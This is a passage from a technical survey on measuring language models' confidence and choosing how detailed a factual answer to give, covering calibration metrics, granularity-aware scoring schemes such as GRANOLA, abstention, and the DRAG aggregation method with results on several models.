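where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Tao and colleagues measured both properties for gpt-oss-120b on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and PopQA, an easier set.

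| Measure | SimpleQA AUROC | SimpleQA ECE | PopQA AUROC | PopQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 73% | 56 points | 74% | 31 points |
| P(True) | 49% | 58 points | 56% | 34 points |
| Perplexity | 71% | 69 points | 81% | 32 points |
| Agreement by meaning | 78% | 34 points | 78% | 22 points |

On SimpleQA, stated confidence had a better AUROC and a lower calibration error than perplexity and P(True), but it still differed from accuracy by an average of 56 points. A measure can have a high AUROC and still be poorly calibrated because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose half of a model's claims were wrong, and it gave 99% confidence to every right claim and 98% to every wrong one. Its AUROC would be perfect, but its calibration error would be nearly 50 points.

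Poor calibration matters when someone has to choose a threshold. In one of Goren and colleagues' examples, the smaller gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor. With a threshold of 75, 38% of the remaining claims were wrong, though a reader might expect at most a quarter to be. A builder can correct for this by choosing the threshold from measured error rates, but only if ranking claims by confidence separates correct claims from wrong ones well. The ranking also has to hold across levels of detail, which it would not if the model, like people, were more overconfident about precise answers than coarse ones.

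No single measure is best in every case. On SimpleQA, the AUROC of stated confidence was 84% for GPT-5 nano but 49% for Claude Sonnet 4. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may differ, so builders should test the measures on the model they are using. For short questions about dates and places, agreement among samples seems the best starting point, because it had the lowest calibration error in the table and its scores are comparable across levels of detail. For long answers, stated confidence is more practical.

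### Confident falsehoods

All these measures estimate how strongly a model supports an answer, but a model can strongly support a false one. If it has learned the wrong birth year for someone, every sample may repeat that year, as happened with Harold Urey. Dividing by the scores of rival answers does not help if the model gives those rivals low scores.

Cheang and colleagues argue that a model's internal signals reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether it is true. Besides probes, they tested agreement among five samples per question. For Llama 3 8B, agreement separated right answers from errors that depended little on the subject's name with an AUROC of 84%, but only 62% for errors that came from a learned association with the name. Token probability did no better than guessing on errors of the second kind.

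Training the model to refuse had the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues trained it to refuse questions where its error depended little on the name, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of questions where the error came from a learned association, slightly below the 29.5% rate for questions it had previously answered correctly. Training it directly on questions with association errors raised the refusal rate for such questions only to 33%.

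Part of this result follows from how Cheang and colleagues define the two kinds of error. They sort errors by how much they depend on the name, so the activations for association errors unsurprisingly resemble those for correct answers. The results for agreement and token probability are harder to explain this way. However, the researchers did not test stated confidence, and they covered only parents, spouses and dates of birth. They left out birthplaces and other facts with answers at several levels of detail, and did not check whether wrong dates of birth still had the right year.

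A less specific answer would often avoid a confident error. A model that writes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago would be correct if it wrote "the United States" instead, and "the 1890s" would be correct for Urey's birth. But a system that gives less detail only when confidence is low would not do so in these cases. Confident errors therefore limit what any confidence threshold can achieve, especially for well-known subjects. They matter less for obscure subjects, where most errors are of a kind these measures can detect.

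### What retrieval and outside checking can repair

Cheang and colleagues recommend adding retrieval or fact-checking, since a source outside the model can contradict what the model has learned. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested what happens when the source is right and when it is wrong. They gave three models questions with no supporting passage, a correct passage, or a passage that another model had rewritten to include plausible errors, and sampled 15 answers in each condition.

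With correct passages, the models answered many more questions correctly in nearly every sample, and they became less uncertain about questions they had previously got wrong. When the passages were misleading, the models gave almost no right answers to many questions, including some they had answered correctly on their own, and their uncertainty on those questions stayed low. Retrieval can therefore fill gaps and correct learned falsehoods, but a bad source creates new confident errors. Checking whether samples agree does little to catch these errors, because all the samples draw on the same passage.

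Checking the model's answer separately afterwards also has limits. Goren and colleagues built a fact-checking program that searches Wikipedia for evidence, and compared its verdicts with human labels on 500 claims. About 8% of the claims it marked as supported were wrong according to the human labels. It also marks a claim as unsupported when it finds no evidence either way, so it can't distinguish a false claim from a true one that Wikipedia doesn't mention. Wikipedia is likely to omit many true claims about obscure people, about whom models fabricate most.

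Checking can also help to choose the level of detail. Wikipedia may confirm the year a person was born but not the day. A program that checks only the full date would then reject the whole date, while one that also checks the year by itself could keep "1958".

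## Scoring answers for both correctness and detail

A test that measured only accuracy would give top marks to a system that answered "somewhere on Earth" to every question about a birthplace. Less extreme vagueness also inflates accuracy. When Ellinger and Groh reduced the dates given by a small model, LFM2.5-1.2B, to the century, accuracy rose from 14% to 87%, although the model knew no more than before. A better score gives more credit to correct answers that are more specific. It also specifies how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, because that determines when it makes sense to abstain.

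### Credit for each level of a hierarchy

Yona and colleagues compare each answer with a whole answer hierarchy, in a scheme they call GRANOLA (from "granularity of labels"). The scorer looks for the finest answer in the hierarchy that shares enough words with the model's answer. GRANOLA accuracy is 1 if there is any match and 0 if there is none. For a match at level i, counting from 1 for the finest,

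informativeness = exp(−λ(i − 1)),

and an answer with no match gets 0. The number λ sets how quickly credit falls. With λ = 0.7, each step roughly halves it. For Fiona Lewis's birthplace, "Westcliff-on-Sea" then earns 1, "Essex" about 0.5 and "England" about 0.25, while all three count as accurate. An abstention earns no informativeness, and Yona and colleagues leave it out when they average accuracy. A system can therefore raise its accuracy by abstaining on hard questions, but it can't raise its informativeness that way.

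Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025), in *InFact*, train models with a reward that declines more slowly from level to level. A correct answer at level j earns 1/√j, so the first three levels earn 1, 0.71 and 0.58. An abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1.

Both schemes need questions with several accepted answers. Yona and colleagues built such a dataset, GRANOLA-EQ, from EntityQuestions, a set of questions made from Wikidata facts with templates such as "Where was [X] born?". They dropped relations whose answers are already coarse, such as the continent a country is in, which left 16 of 24. For each question, they gave PaLM 2-L Wikidata's short descriptions of the subject and the answer, and the model wrote a list of coarser and coarser answers. The descriptions help keep the list relevant. For example, Michael Madhusudan Dutta, who translated a play into English, can become "an Indian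 poet", but not a description based on an irrelevant detail about him.

About 30% of the names matched more than one Wikidata entry. In these cases, the researchers took the entry with the lowest identification number. For "Berlin", this selects the German capital over the Berlin in Maryland. The rule sometimes picked the wrong entry, such as a motorcycle manufacturer for a question about who performed *Orbit*. The researchers used a model to find and remove such mismatches, and their cleaning steps affected 16% of the dataset. The final version has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 accepted answers each.

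They then checked 124 questions and their 358 answers by hand. All the answers were factually correct, but about 9% of the examples had levels in the wrong order, such as "a public university" before "a public university in Utah". Another 6% included what Yona and colleagues call a trivial answer, one that someone could give without seeing the name in the question. "Earth" is trivial for any birthplace, and "a music label" is trivial for any question about someone's music label. Trivial answers earn nothing if they are left off the list.

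Measuring an answer's similarity to the most specific reference answer does not replace a hierarchy. When Yona and colleagues tried BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, answers that were correct only at a coarser level averaged 0.28, almost the same as wrong answers at 0.26. Exact matches averaged 0.83. Matching by shared words also produces errors. In one of their examples, "London" matched "London Borough of Sutton", which is more specific than the model's answer.

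### Measuring detail as information

The level numbers in a hierarchy have no fixed meaning. "England" is third for Fiona Lewis but would be second in a hierarchy that went straight from town to country, so the same answer could earn 0.25 or 0.5. Goren and colleagues avoid this by measuring how far a claim narrows the possibilities. If |E| is the number of things of the relevant kind, such as people, and |E_c| is the number that fit the claim, then

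information = 1 − log|E_c| / log|E|.

The counts come from Wikidata, which lists 12,352,844 people, including 20,313 born in London and 135,340 born in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. A claim that fits only one person scores 1. "Is a person" scores 0, and so would "was born on Earth" if it fits everyone on the list.

Goren and colleagues score a long answer by adding up the information in its distinct claims. They divide this sum by the total for the original draft to get *coverage*, the share of the original information that the edited answer keeps. For example, changing "London" to "England" keeps about 70% of that claim's information. Coverage doesn't depend on whether claims are true, so a false birthplace counts as much as a true one that fits equally many people. Readers therefore need to consider it alongside *risk*, the share of stated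 claims that are wrong.

Ellinger and Groh combine correctness and detail in a single number. They first define the gain from an answer as

G = log(prior / remaining) / log(prior / finest),

where "prior" is the range of possibilities before the answer, "remaining" is the range the answer leaves open, and "finest" is the range left by the finest possible answer. For dates, the prior is 1,000 years and the finest answer is one day. A year leaves a range of one year, so G = log 1,000 / log 365,000 = 0.54. A month earns 0.73, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. For places, the prior is the 1,092 cities in their data. A typical country leaves 32 of these and earns 0.51, while a typical continent leaves 307 and earns 0.18.

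The *utility* of an answer is G if it is correct, 0 if the model gives no answer, and −1 if it is wrong. For Mark Bils, "1958" scores 0.54. "22 March 1958" scores −1 even though the year is right, and "22 March 1858" would score the same. Treating both mistakes alike makes sense if the reader can't tell which part of a date to trust, but the people in Yaniv and Foster's study readily forgave near misses.

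### Choosing between a day, a year and a decade

Suppose a model is 30% confident in its best full date, 90% confident in the year and 97% confident in the decade, and that these figures are well calibrated. If p is its confidence in an answer, the expected utility is

p × G − (1 − p) = p(1 + G) − 1.

| Answer | Credit if right (G) | Confidence (p) | Expected utility | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
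| Full date | 1 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| Year | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Decade | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| "I don't know" | – | – | 0 | – |

The model should give the year. Giving only the decade would add 7 percentage points of confidence, which doesn't make up for the lost detail.

The last column shows the confidence at which an answer is exactly as good as abstaining. Setting p(1 + G) − 1 to 0 gives

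p = 1 / (1 + G).

A coarser answer has a higher break-even confidence because it scores lower when right but gets the same penalty when wrong. For a century, it is 85%. A single threshold for every level is therefore not ideal under this score. With a threshold of 80%, a system would state a century it was 82% sure of, even though abstaining has a higher expected utility.

An answer that passes the break-even point is better than no answer, but one at another level of detail may be better still. The best level is the one with the highest p(1 + G), as long as that value is above 1. In the example, the value for the year is 0.90 × 1.54 = 1.39, so the model would need to be at least 69% confident in a full date before giving it.

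These results depend on the penalty for an error. If the penalty is c, the break-even confidence becomes c / (c + G). With c = 4, the expected utility in the example is 0.09 for the year and 0.23 for the decade, so the model should give the decade.

If errors carry no penalty, expected utility is p × G, which is never below the 0 for abstaining. Abstaining is therefore never the better choice, as on standard tests that give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. Removing the penalty also makes the model less cautious about detail. In the example, the year still has the highest expected utility, but the model would now need only 49% confidence in a full date to prefer it, instead of 69%.

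GRANOLA informativeness is a rule of this kind, so it needs a separate accuracy figure. Ellinger and Groh note that Cohen and colleagues also penalize errors during training but not during evaluation. Penalizing errors can change which model scores higher. With a penalty of 1 per error, Ellinger and Groh's fine-tuned version of Ministral 3 3B scores 0.05 on places, compared with −0.12 for the original. The original scores higher without the penalty, at 0.44 compared with 0.11.

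### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A long answer can contain exact, coarse and missing claims at once. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, score such answers with *overcommitment-aware utility*. A system can keep each claim in a draft as it is, replace it with a coarser version or omit it. These choices have weights of w = 1, 0.6 and 0. A stated claim earns its weight if the evidence supports it and −1 if the evidence doesn't, and an omitted claim earns 0. The score is the average over all m claims in the draft:

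(1/m) × Σ [w × s − e × (1 − s)],

where e is 1 if the system states the claim and 0 if it omits it, and s is 1 if the evidence supports the version stated and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a draft has four claims. The system keeps one that is supported, makes one coarser so that it is supported, keeps one that is unsupported and omits the last. The score is (1 + 0.6 − 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.15. Huang and colleagues also report three figures that help explain the score. *Support precision* is the share of stated claims that are supported, here two of three, or 67%. *Specificity retention* is the total weight of the stated claims, supported or not, divided by the number of claims in the draft, or 2.6/4 = 0.65. *Supported specificity* counts only the weights of supported claims and is 1.6/4 = 0.40.

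For a single claim, this is the same calculation as Ellinger and Groh's utility, with 0.6 in place of G. The break-even confidence for a coarse claim is therefore 1/1.6, or 62.5%. The fixed weight is easy to apply because it doesn't require counting cities or people. But it gives "March 1958" and "the twentieth century" the same score as replacements for "22 March 1958", whereas Ellinger and Groh's values for them are 0.73 and 0.18.

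### Text without a hierarchy

Many answers don't fit a ready-made hierarchy. *Granuscore* estimates the level of detail of any text, on a scale where lower scores mean finer detail. It gives these scores to five sentences about the skateboarder Tony Hawk:

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Tony Hawk was born in San Diego. | 29 |
| Tony Hawk was born in California. | 40 |
| Tony Hawk was born in the United States. | 55 |
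| A skateboarder was born in the United States. | 75 |
| A sportsman was born in the United States. | 82 |

The method in *Granuscore* starts from a language model trained on WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. The model places each phrase in a curved space, with general terms near the centre and specific ones further out. The method measures the phrase's distance from the centre and compares the phrase with 999 fixed reference entities. A set of decision trees, trained on the levels in GRANOLA-EQ, turns these measurements into a score. The method then converts the score to a percentile among about 119,000 WordNet nouns, so a phrase that scores 30 is more specific than roughly 70% of them. A sentence's score is the average of its phrases' scores, and a longer text's score is the average of its sentences' scores after dropping the least specific fifth of them.

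On GRANOLA-EQ answers held back from training, Granuscore put 89% of pairs from the same hierarchy in the right order, compared with 82% for GPT-4.1 mini and 52% for counting words. It also correctly ordered 84% of pairs drawn from the whole test set, most of which come from unrelated hierarchies. However, PaLM 2-L wrote the levels used in these tests. Ellinger and Groh compared Granuscore with human judgments of whether one answer was finer than, coarser than or equal to another. Across 162 pairs, Granuscore agreed with people 58% of the time and a rule based on word count agreed 64% of the time. Combining the two raised agreement to 70%, and GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model used as a judge, reached 75%. Granuscore alone therefore seems too weak to decide which of two answers is finer, though it may be good enough for averages over thousands of answers.

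Granuscore also doesn't measure correctness, and it can't identify abstentions. In *Granuscore*, responses that made no attempt to answer averaged 72.5, slightly coarser than correct answers at 69.6. Ellinger and Groh therefore judge correctness and detail separately when comparing two answers to the same question. They prefer a correct answer to an abstention and an abstention to a wrong answer. If both answers are correct, they prefer the more detailed one. This rule doesn't need a numerical score for detail, but it can show only which system wins more often, not by how much.

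### Counting excessive abstention

*Excessive abstention* means giving no answer when the model could have supported an exact or coarser one. The total abstention rate doesn't measure this, because it also includes abstentions that are right. Counting excessive abstentions requires estimating what the model could have said instead.

The first step is to find the abstentions. "The exact day is unknown, but she died in 1900" does not give the day but still answers the question, so it should not count as an abstention. Ellinger and Groh used GPT-6 Luna to make this distinction where simple rules could not, and its labels matched the human labels on 59 of 60 responses.

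The second step is to ask the same model each of those questions again, without inviting it to abstain, and sample several answers. Their agreement at each level of the hierarchy gives the confidence for that level. The abstention was excessive if the confidence at any level exceeds the break-even confidence for that level. This rule excludes trivial answers. "Somewhere on Earth" has a G of 0, so its break-even confidence is 100%, which no confidence can exceed.

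Excessive abstention can be reported as a share of all abstentions or as a share of the questions the system could have given a worthwhile answer to. Suppose a system abstains on 100 of 1,000 questions, and the samples support a worthwhile answer to 800 of the 1,000, including 40 of the 100 it abstained on. Then 40% of its abstentions are excessive, and it withheld 5% (40/800) of the worthwhile answers it could have given. The second figure is better for comparing systems, because a system can lower the first by abstaining on more questions it has no worthwhile answer to, without giving any more useful answers.

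Checking how many of the withheld answers were correct is also useful, because samples can agree on a falsehood. If most were wrong, the system may have had good reason to abstain, and the problem is the confidence estimate.

Huang and colleagues provide a way to count how many claims omitted from long answers had a version that the evidence supported. They compute the result of an ideal policy that keeps each claim if the evidence supports it, uses a coarser version if the evidence supports only that, and otherwise omits the claim. In their largest test, this policy omitted 649 of 11,705 claims. A system that could only accept or reject whole answers omitted 4,340, so at least 3,691 of those had a supported version. However, the ideal policy uses the answer key, so this count may include claims that the model got right by luck.

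### Controls

A system might score well just because coarse answers are usually right, so a high score doesn't show that it matches detail to confidence. Comparisons with simpler systems help rule out this explanation.

As one control, Ellinger and Groh reduce the original model's answers to a fixed level of detail, such as the year, and leave coarser answers and abstentions unchanged. They choose the level that gives the highest utility on the test questions, which makes the control hard to beat. For dates, this was the century for LFM2.5-1.2B and the year for the other three models. If varying the level of detail helps, a system that does so should score higher than this control. But it could also score higher because it abstains more often than the original model. A stricter control would also let the fixed-level system abstain when its confidence is low.

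Another control is a generic answer written from the question alone. Ellinger and Groh use sentences such as "*Henriade* was written by an author" and treat them as correct. A model beats the generic answer only by being both correct and more specific. The generic answer won more often than it lost against every model they tested, partly because any error or abstention loses to it. Each model's win rate is more informative, because it measures how often the model adds correct detail. Generic answers could also be harder to beat. If most of the people in a dataset were born in Europe, always answering "Europe" would often be correct without using any information about them.

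The simplest control is a system that always abstains, which scores 0 under Ellinger and Groh's utility. Any system with a negative score therefore does worse than never answering. LFM2.5-1.2B, for example, scored −0.74 on dates before any changes. This comparison is meaningless if the score doesn't penalize errors, because then no system can score below 0.

For long answers, a fair test compares error rates at equal coverage. Suppose one system keeps 60% of the original information and 20% of its claims are wrong, while another keeps 90% and 30% are wrong. The first has fewer errors, but the second might have only 15% if it also cut its answers to 60%. Goren and colleagues vary the confidence threshold and plot risk against coverage. They summarize the curve by its area,

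AURC = ∫ R(φ) dφ,

where R(φ) is the risk at coverage φ. A smaller area means fewer errors on average across the range of coverage. When two systems reach different ranges, they compute the area only over the part that both cover. Some methods, such as a single prompt, give one point instead of a curve. For these, Goren and colleagues find where their own system has the same coverage and compare the risks there.

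Like Huang and colleagues, they also test a system that deletes uncertain claims instead of making them coarser. Without this control, it would be unclear whether the coarser claims helped or the improvement came entirely from removing bad claims.

### Who sets the value of detail

In all these scores, researchers decide how much detail is worth. Yona and colleagues leave λ adjustable, Huang and colleagues chose 0.6, and Ellinger and Groh chose a prior of 1,000 years and an error penalty of 1. Cohen and colleagues assume the most informative correct answer is best, but acknowledge other preferences may suit some users or applications. A reader of a history book, for example, may care only about the decade. A developer should therefore set these values for the intended use and check whether the ranking of systems changes under other reasonable values.

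Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, weight facts by importance. They extract facts from sources such as Wikipedia, and a model rates each from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and its salience to the topic. A fact's importance is a weighted sum of the two ratings. An answer's score is the total importance of the facts it includes, divided by the total importance of all the facts. Unlike coverage, which compares an edited answer with its own draft, this score penalizes an answer for omitting a fact, such as a birthplace, that the draft never mentioned. But it counts each fact as either included or not, so an answer that gives only the year would presumably get no credit for a reference fact that gives the full date. It therefore can't replace a score that credits coarser answers. The ratings also come from a model, so they may not match what readers consider important.

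Measuring detail as information makes the values less arbitrary, but the formulas assume that all possibilities are equally likely. Goren and colleagues treat every person in Wikidata this way, and Ellinger and Groh do the same for every day in 1,000 years and every city on their list. A reader usually knows that some possibilities are more likely than others. For a living footballer, "born in the twentieth or twenty-first century" gives the reader no new information. If the reader already knows the century, the range of possible dates shrinks to 100 years, the value of a year falls from 0.54 to 0.44, and its break-even confidence rises from 65% to 70%. Ellinger and Groh's values for places are also averages, so naming a country gets a value of 0.51 even if the country has only one city on the list and naming it identifies the city.

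The counts are uncertain because Wikidata records only a small and uneven selection of people. Goren and colleagues checked their information scores for 500 claims against estimates by an AI agent that could search the web. The correlation was 0.75, and about half the scores were within 0.05 of the agent's estimates. The average difference was 0.135, larger than the gap between the scores for "born in London" and "born in England". A human's estimates for 100 of the claims gave similar results. Errors of this size matter more when choosing between two versions of one claim than when scoring a long answer, where many of them cancel out.

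Automatic judges add further errors. GPT-6 Luna agreed with the final human labels on correctness for 93% of 96 answers. When judging which of two answers was more specific, it agreed with them on only 74% of 200 pairs. People find this second task hard too, and Ellinger and Groh's two annotators initially agreed on 68% of the pairs. Software errors in interpreting place names can also change a result. Ellinger and Groh corrected 417 such errors, and doing so reversed the ranking of the original and fine-tuned versions of Gemma 4 31B. The corrections helped only the systems they were comparing against, possibly because the fine-tuned models wrote shorter answers that were easier to interpret. A small difference in score between a terse system and a wordy one may therefore come from the scoring software.

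## Prompts and decoding methods that choose the level of detail

The method that uses the least compute is to tell the model, in a sentence or two of the prompt, to match its level of detail to its confidence. This uses about as much compute as an ordinary answer.

### Asking in the prompt

Yona and colleagues compared three instructions. The first was "Answer the question, or output IDK", where IDK stands for "I don't know". The second told the model to output IDK only "if you are not certain of the answer". The third also allowed an answer "at a level of granularity that fits your uncertainty".

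Ellinger and Groh wrote a more explicit version of the third. Their instruction begins "Answer at a level of detail you are confident is correct", then tells the model to give a broader answer when it is unsure of the finer details and to say "I don't know" only if it has no confident answer at any level. Goren and colleagues tried adding a confidence threshold, telling the model to include only information it was at least, say, 80% confident about. This assumes the model can estimate its confidence accurately, which seems optimistic because the confidence models state can be poorly calibrated.

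Giving a model the option to abstain can also make it abstain too often. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found that adding "Unknown" to the answer options made models abstain on questions they could answer. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated random word had a similar effect, so some of this abstention has little to do with doubt. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports better results with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question, telling models to reply "I don't know" when there was too little evidence to answer. Models abstained more often but still answered about as many of the questions they should have answered. It may therefore be safer to describe when to abstain than to list abstention among the options. However, a question with too little evidence is different from a question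 about a fact the model never learned. Ivgi and colleagues found that models kept fabricating answers to questions about unlearned facts even after seeing examples of how to abstain.

Choosing a level of detail is harder than abstaining, because the model has to take account of all the answers it might have given. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this in a single reply by asking 16 of them to summarize every answer they considered possible. They then gave each summary to a second model in place of real samples and scored how well that model filled in words missing from a new answer (lower is better). Qwen2.5 72B scored 91 with its ordinary answer, 94 with a summary, and 96 when it reasoned about the possibilities before summarizing. It scored 84 when it summarized 20 answers it had actually sampled.

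Most of the other models also did best with samples. When models reasoned first, they often expressed doubt that their samples didn't show. On 36% of questions, Qwen's reasoned summary named several possibilities even though its samples all agreed. Newer models may be better at this, but the result suggests that a model should see its own samples before it decides how much detail to give.

### Decoding with Response Aggregation

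Yona and colleagues had already built a method on this idea, called Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG). It has three steps:

1. Sample N answers to the question at temperature T, a setting that controls how random the sampling is.
2. Show the question and the N answers to a model, the aggregator, and ask for "the most specific answer that is still consistent with all the original responses".
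3. Return that answer, or IDK if the responses have nothing meaningful in common.

The aggregator's prompt includes two worked examples. In one, the responses Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin become "Germany". In the other, three dates in 1937 become "1937". The three sampled birthdays for Mark Bils should likewise become "1958".

Both N and T affect how coarse the result is. If a model gives token i the probability p_i, sampling at temperature T uses

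p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

instead. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At T = 0.5 these become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 they become 47%, 33% and 19%. A low temperature therefore makes the samples agree more than the model's own probabilities warrant, and near zero DRAG just returns the model's ordinary answer. A high temperature spreads the samples out and pushes the result towards coarser answers. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it is the natural choice if agreement is supposed to measure confidence.

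More samples also lead to coarser answers. If the aggregator follows its instruction strictly, an answer survives only when all N samples support it, which has probability p^N when the model's confidence at that level of detail is p. For the little-known chemist whose sampled birthplaces were 90% French, "France" would survive 73% of the time with 3 samples, 35% with 10 and 12% with 20, because a single "Geneva" turns it into "Europe".

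N therefore sets a confidence threshold. An answer has an even chance of surviving when p = 0.5^(1/N), which is 79% for 3 samples and 97% for 20. A developer who adds samples to estimate the model's confidence better will also make the system more cautious, perhaps without meaning to. These figures are only a rough guide, because in practice the aggregator is a language model and may ignore a stray answer.

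*Self-consistency*, an older method, uses a majority vote instead of the aggregator and returns the most common answer. For the chemist's 20 samples, self-consistency returns "Lyon", Ellinger and Groh's voting rule returns "France", and a strict version of DRAG returns "Europe".

Self-consistency picks from the sampled answers, so it can return "France" only if "France" is among them. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the output with the lowest expected loss, has the same limit when its candidates are all sampled answers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) extend this method to account for uncertainty about the model's parameters and use the expected loss to decide when to abstain. Unlike self-consistency and minimum Bayes risk decoding, DRAG can write an answer that no sample contained.

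### The original results

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested DRAG on the medium and large versions of PaLM 2, using their GRANOLA-EQ questions. The models had no access to outside sources. They compared DRAG with the three prompts, self-consistency, and greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

The paper's headline gain of nearly 20 points in accuracy is the difference between two scores for the same DRAG answers, one accepting correct answers at any level of detail and the other accepting only the most detailed level. It is not DRAG's lead over greedy decoding, for which the same difference was about 5 points. The larger difference for DRAG means that many of its answers are correct but coarse. The prompt asking for a suitable level of detail produced a difference similar to DRAG's, so on these models a single instruction also made answers coarser.

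For the medium model, all the alternatives to greedy decoding reduced wrong answers from 50% to between 35% and 37%. With DRAG, about 20% of replies were correct but coarse and 7% were "I don't know". With abstention prompts, the figures were about 5% and 20%. By subtraction, exact correct answers fell from about 45% with greedy decoding to about 37% with DRAG and 39% with abstention. DRAG and abstention therefore lost similar numbers of exact answers and prevented similar numbers of errors, but DRAG often gave a useful coarse answer where the abstaining model gave none.

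Losing those exact answers reduces informativeness, but Yona and colleagues found that DRAG's informativeness score was still higher than that of greedy decoding, while the abstention prompts lowered the score. On the rounded figures above, DRAG lost 8 points of exact answers and gained 15 points of coarse ones, so it is better than greedy decoding only if a coarse answer is worth more than about 8/15, or 53%, of an exact one. The first coarser level is given a value close to that when λ = 0.7, so a reader who values detail more highly could reasonably prefer greedy decoding.

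DRAG helped most with obscure subjects. Yona and colleagues sorted the questions by page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. Accuracy at the finest level dropped steeply as subjects became less popular, but DRAG's accuracy across all levels flattened out, while greedy decoding's did not. The researchers conclude that models know coarser facts about rare subjects, though lucky guesses could also explain some of the flattening.

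### Results on newer models

PaLM 2 is several generations old. In November 2026, Ellinger and Groh repeated the comparison with four recent models, asking for the dates and places of birth and death of about 160 well-known people. They sampled 20 answers to each question from each model, then had the same model aggregate them. The table gives each model's utility score, where always abstaining would score 0.

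| Model and question type | Ordinary answer | "I don't know" prompt | Broader-answer prompt | DRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B, dates | −0.74 | −0.71 | −0.74 | −0.36 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B, places | −0.34 | −0.28 | −0.33 | −0.35 |
| Ministral 3 3B, dates | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.33 |
| Ministral 3 3B, places | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, dates | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
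| Qwen3.5-9B, places | −0.19 | −0.08 | −0.17 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B, dates | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B, places | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Averaged over the eight rows, the "I don't know" prompt adds 0.05 to the ordinary score, the broader-answer prompt 0.02 and DRAG 0.17. The broader-answer prompt worked best on Gemma, the largest model, where it raised accuracy on places from 59% to 65% and gave the best score in its row. On Ministral it made answers about places worse. A developer with a strong model should probably try the prompt first, since it is nearly free. (Models trained to choose their own level of detail beat DRAG in some of these rows and lost in others.)

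DRAG failed in some cases that its average doesn't show. For LFM, accuracy on dates fell from 14% to 9% even though utility rose. Both can happen only if many wrong answers were replaced by no answer. Judging by the figures, about half of all replies changed this way. Ellinger and Groh inspected some of LFM's outputs and found that the model had repeated text from the aggregation prompt instead of combining the samples. Summarizing 20 answers may be harder for a small model than producing one.

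Ministral's accuracy on dates also fell, from 38% to 23%. Its ordinary answers usually had the right year, so the aggregation step probably caused the drop. A short program that counts votes for each year avoids this problem for dates. Where no such program exists, a stronger model could do the aggregating, but it might add facts that did not come from the first model.

DRAG also takes extra compute because it samples repeatedly, though the added delay can be fairly small, probably because the samples can run in parallel. In Kirchhof and colleagues' tests, an ordinary answer took 1.6 seconds on average, and sampling 20 answers and summarizing them took 4.5 seconds.

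Aggregation also can't correct a falsehood that all the samples share, such as Gemma's wrong birth year for Harold Urey. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, with 50 samples per question. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. These questions need reasoning as well as recall, and the model is old, so the error rate may be quite different for birthplaces. Ding also found signs that GPT and Claude models choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts. If so, mixing samples from two models would remove only some of the shared errors.

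### Constraining the model token by token

Sampling would be unnecessary if a system could detect the model's doubt as it writes and steer it to a coarser wording in the same pass. Such a constraint would have to block specific continuations when confidence is low, or at least make them less likely. A simple version might score each candidate token v as

log p(v) − β × (1 − c) × d(v),

where c is the model's confidence in the detail it is about to give, d(v) is how specific the token would make the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When c is 1 the penalty disappears. The difficulty is in measuring c and d(v).

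A single token often doesn't reveal how specific the answer will be. "West" could begin "Westcliff-on-Sea", "West Sussex" or "Western Europe". A constraint that penalized only days and months would act too late, because "was born on" already requires a day. The constraint would also have to penalize "on", which is harmless in most other sentences.

A model's confidence in a fact is hard to read from its token probabilities. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "born in 2002", where only the last token, "02", may be wrong. The model can assign high probability to "20" and become uncertain only after it has written half the year. A token can also have low probability because the same fact could be worded another way.

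*The First Token Knows* proposes a cheap measure that illustrates what one token leaves out. *The First Token Knows* (2026) takes the 100 most probable candidates for the first meaningful token of an answer, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and computes

confidence = 1 − H / log 100,

where H is their entropy. If each of the chemist's six possible birthplaces began with a different token and had the same probability as its share of the samples, the confidence would be 1 − 1.57/4.61, or 0.66. It would also be 0.66 if the six cities were in six different countries. The measure can warn that the city is doubtful, but it can't tell the system whether "France" is safe.

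Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag made-up names, dates and citations as the model writes them. They score each name or date by the highest score among its tokens. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 87%, compared with 71% for a version of semantic entropy. The probe is fast enough to use during generation, but it reads a token's activations after the model has chosen that token, so a system would have to go back and rewrite to give a coarser answer. In their demonstration, the system abstains when the risk is high.

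Other methods use token-level signals for different purposes. *Token-Guard* (2026) scores candidate tokens for their risk of hallucination, rather than their specificity, and discards the risky ones. *CoCoLex* (2025), a method for legal text, relies more on words copied from a source document when entropy is high.

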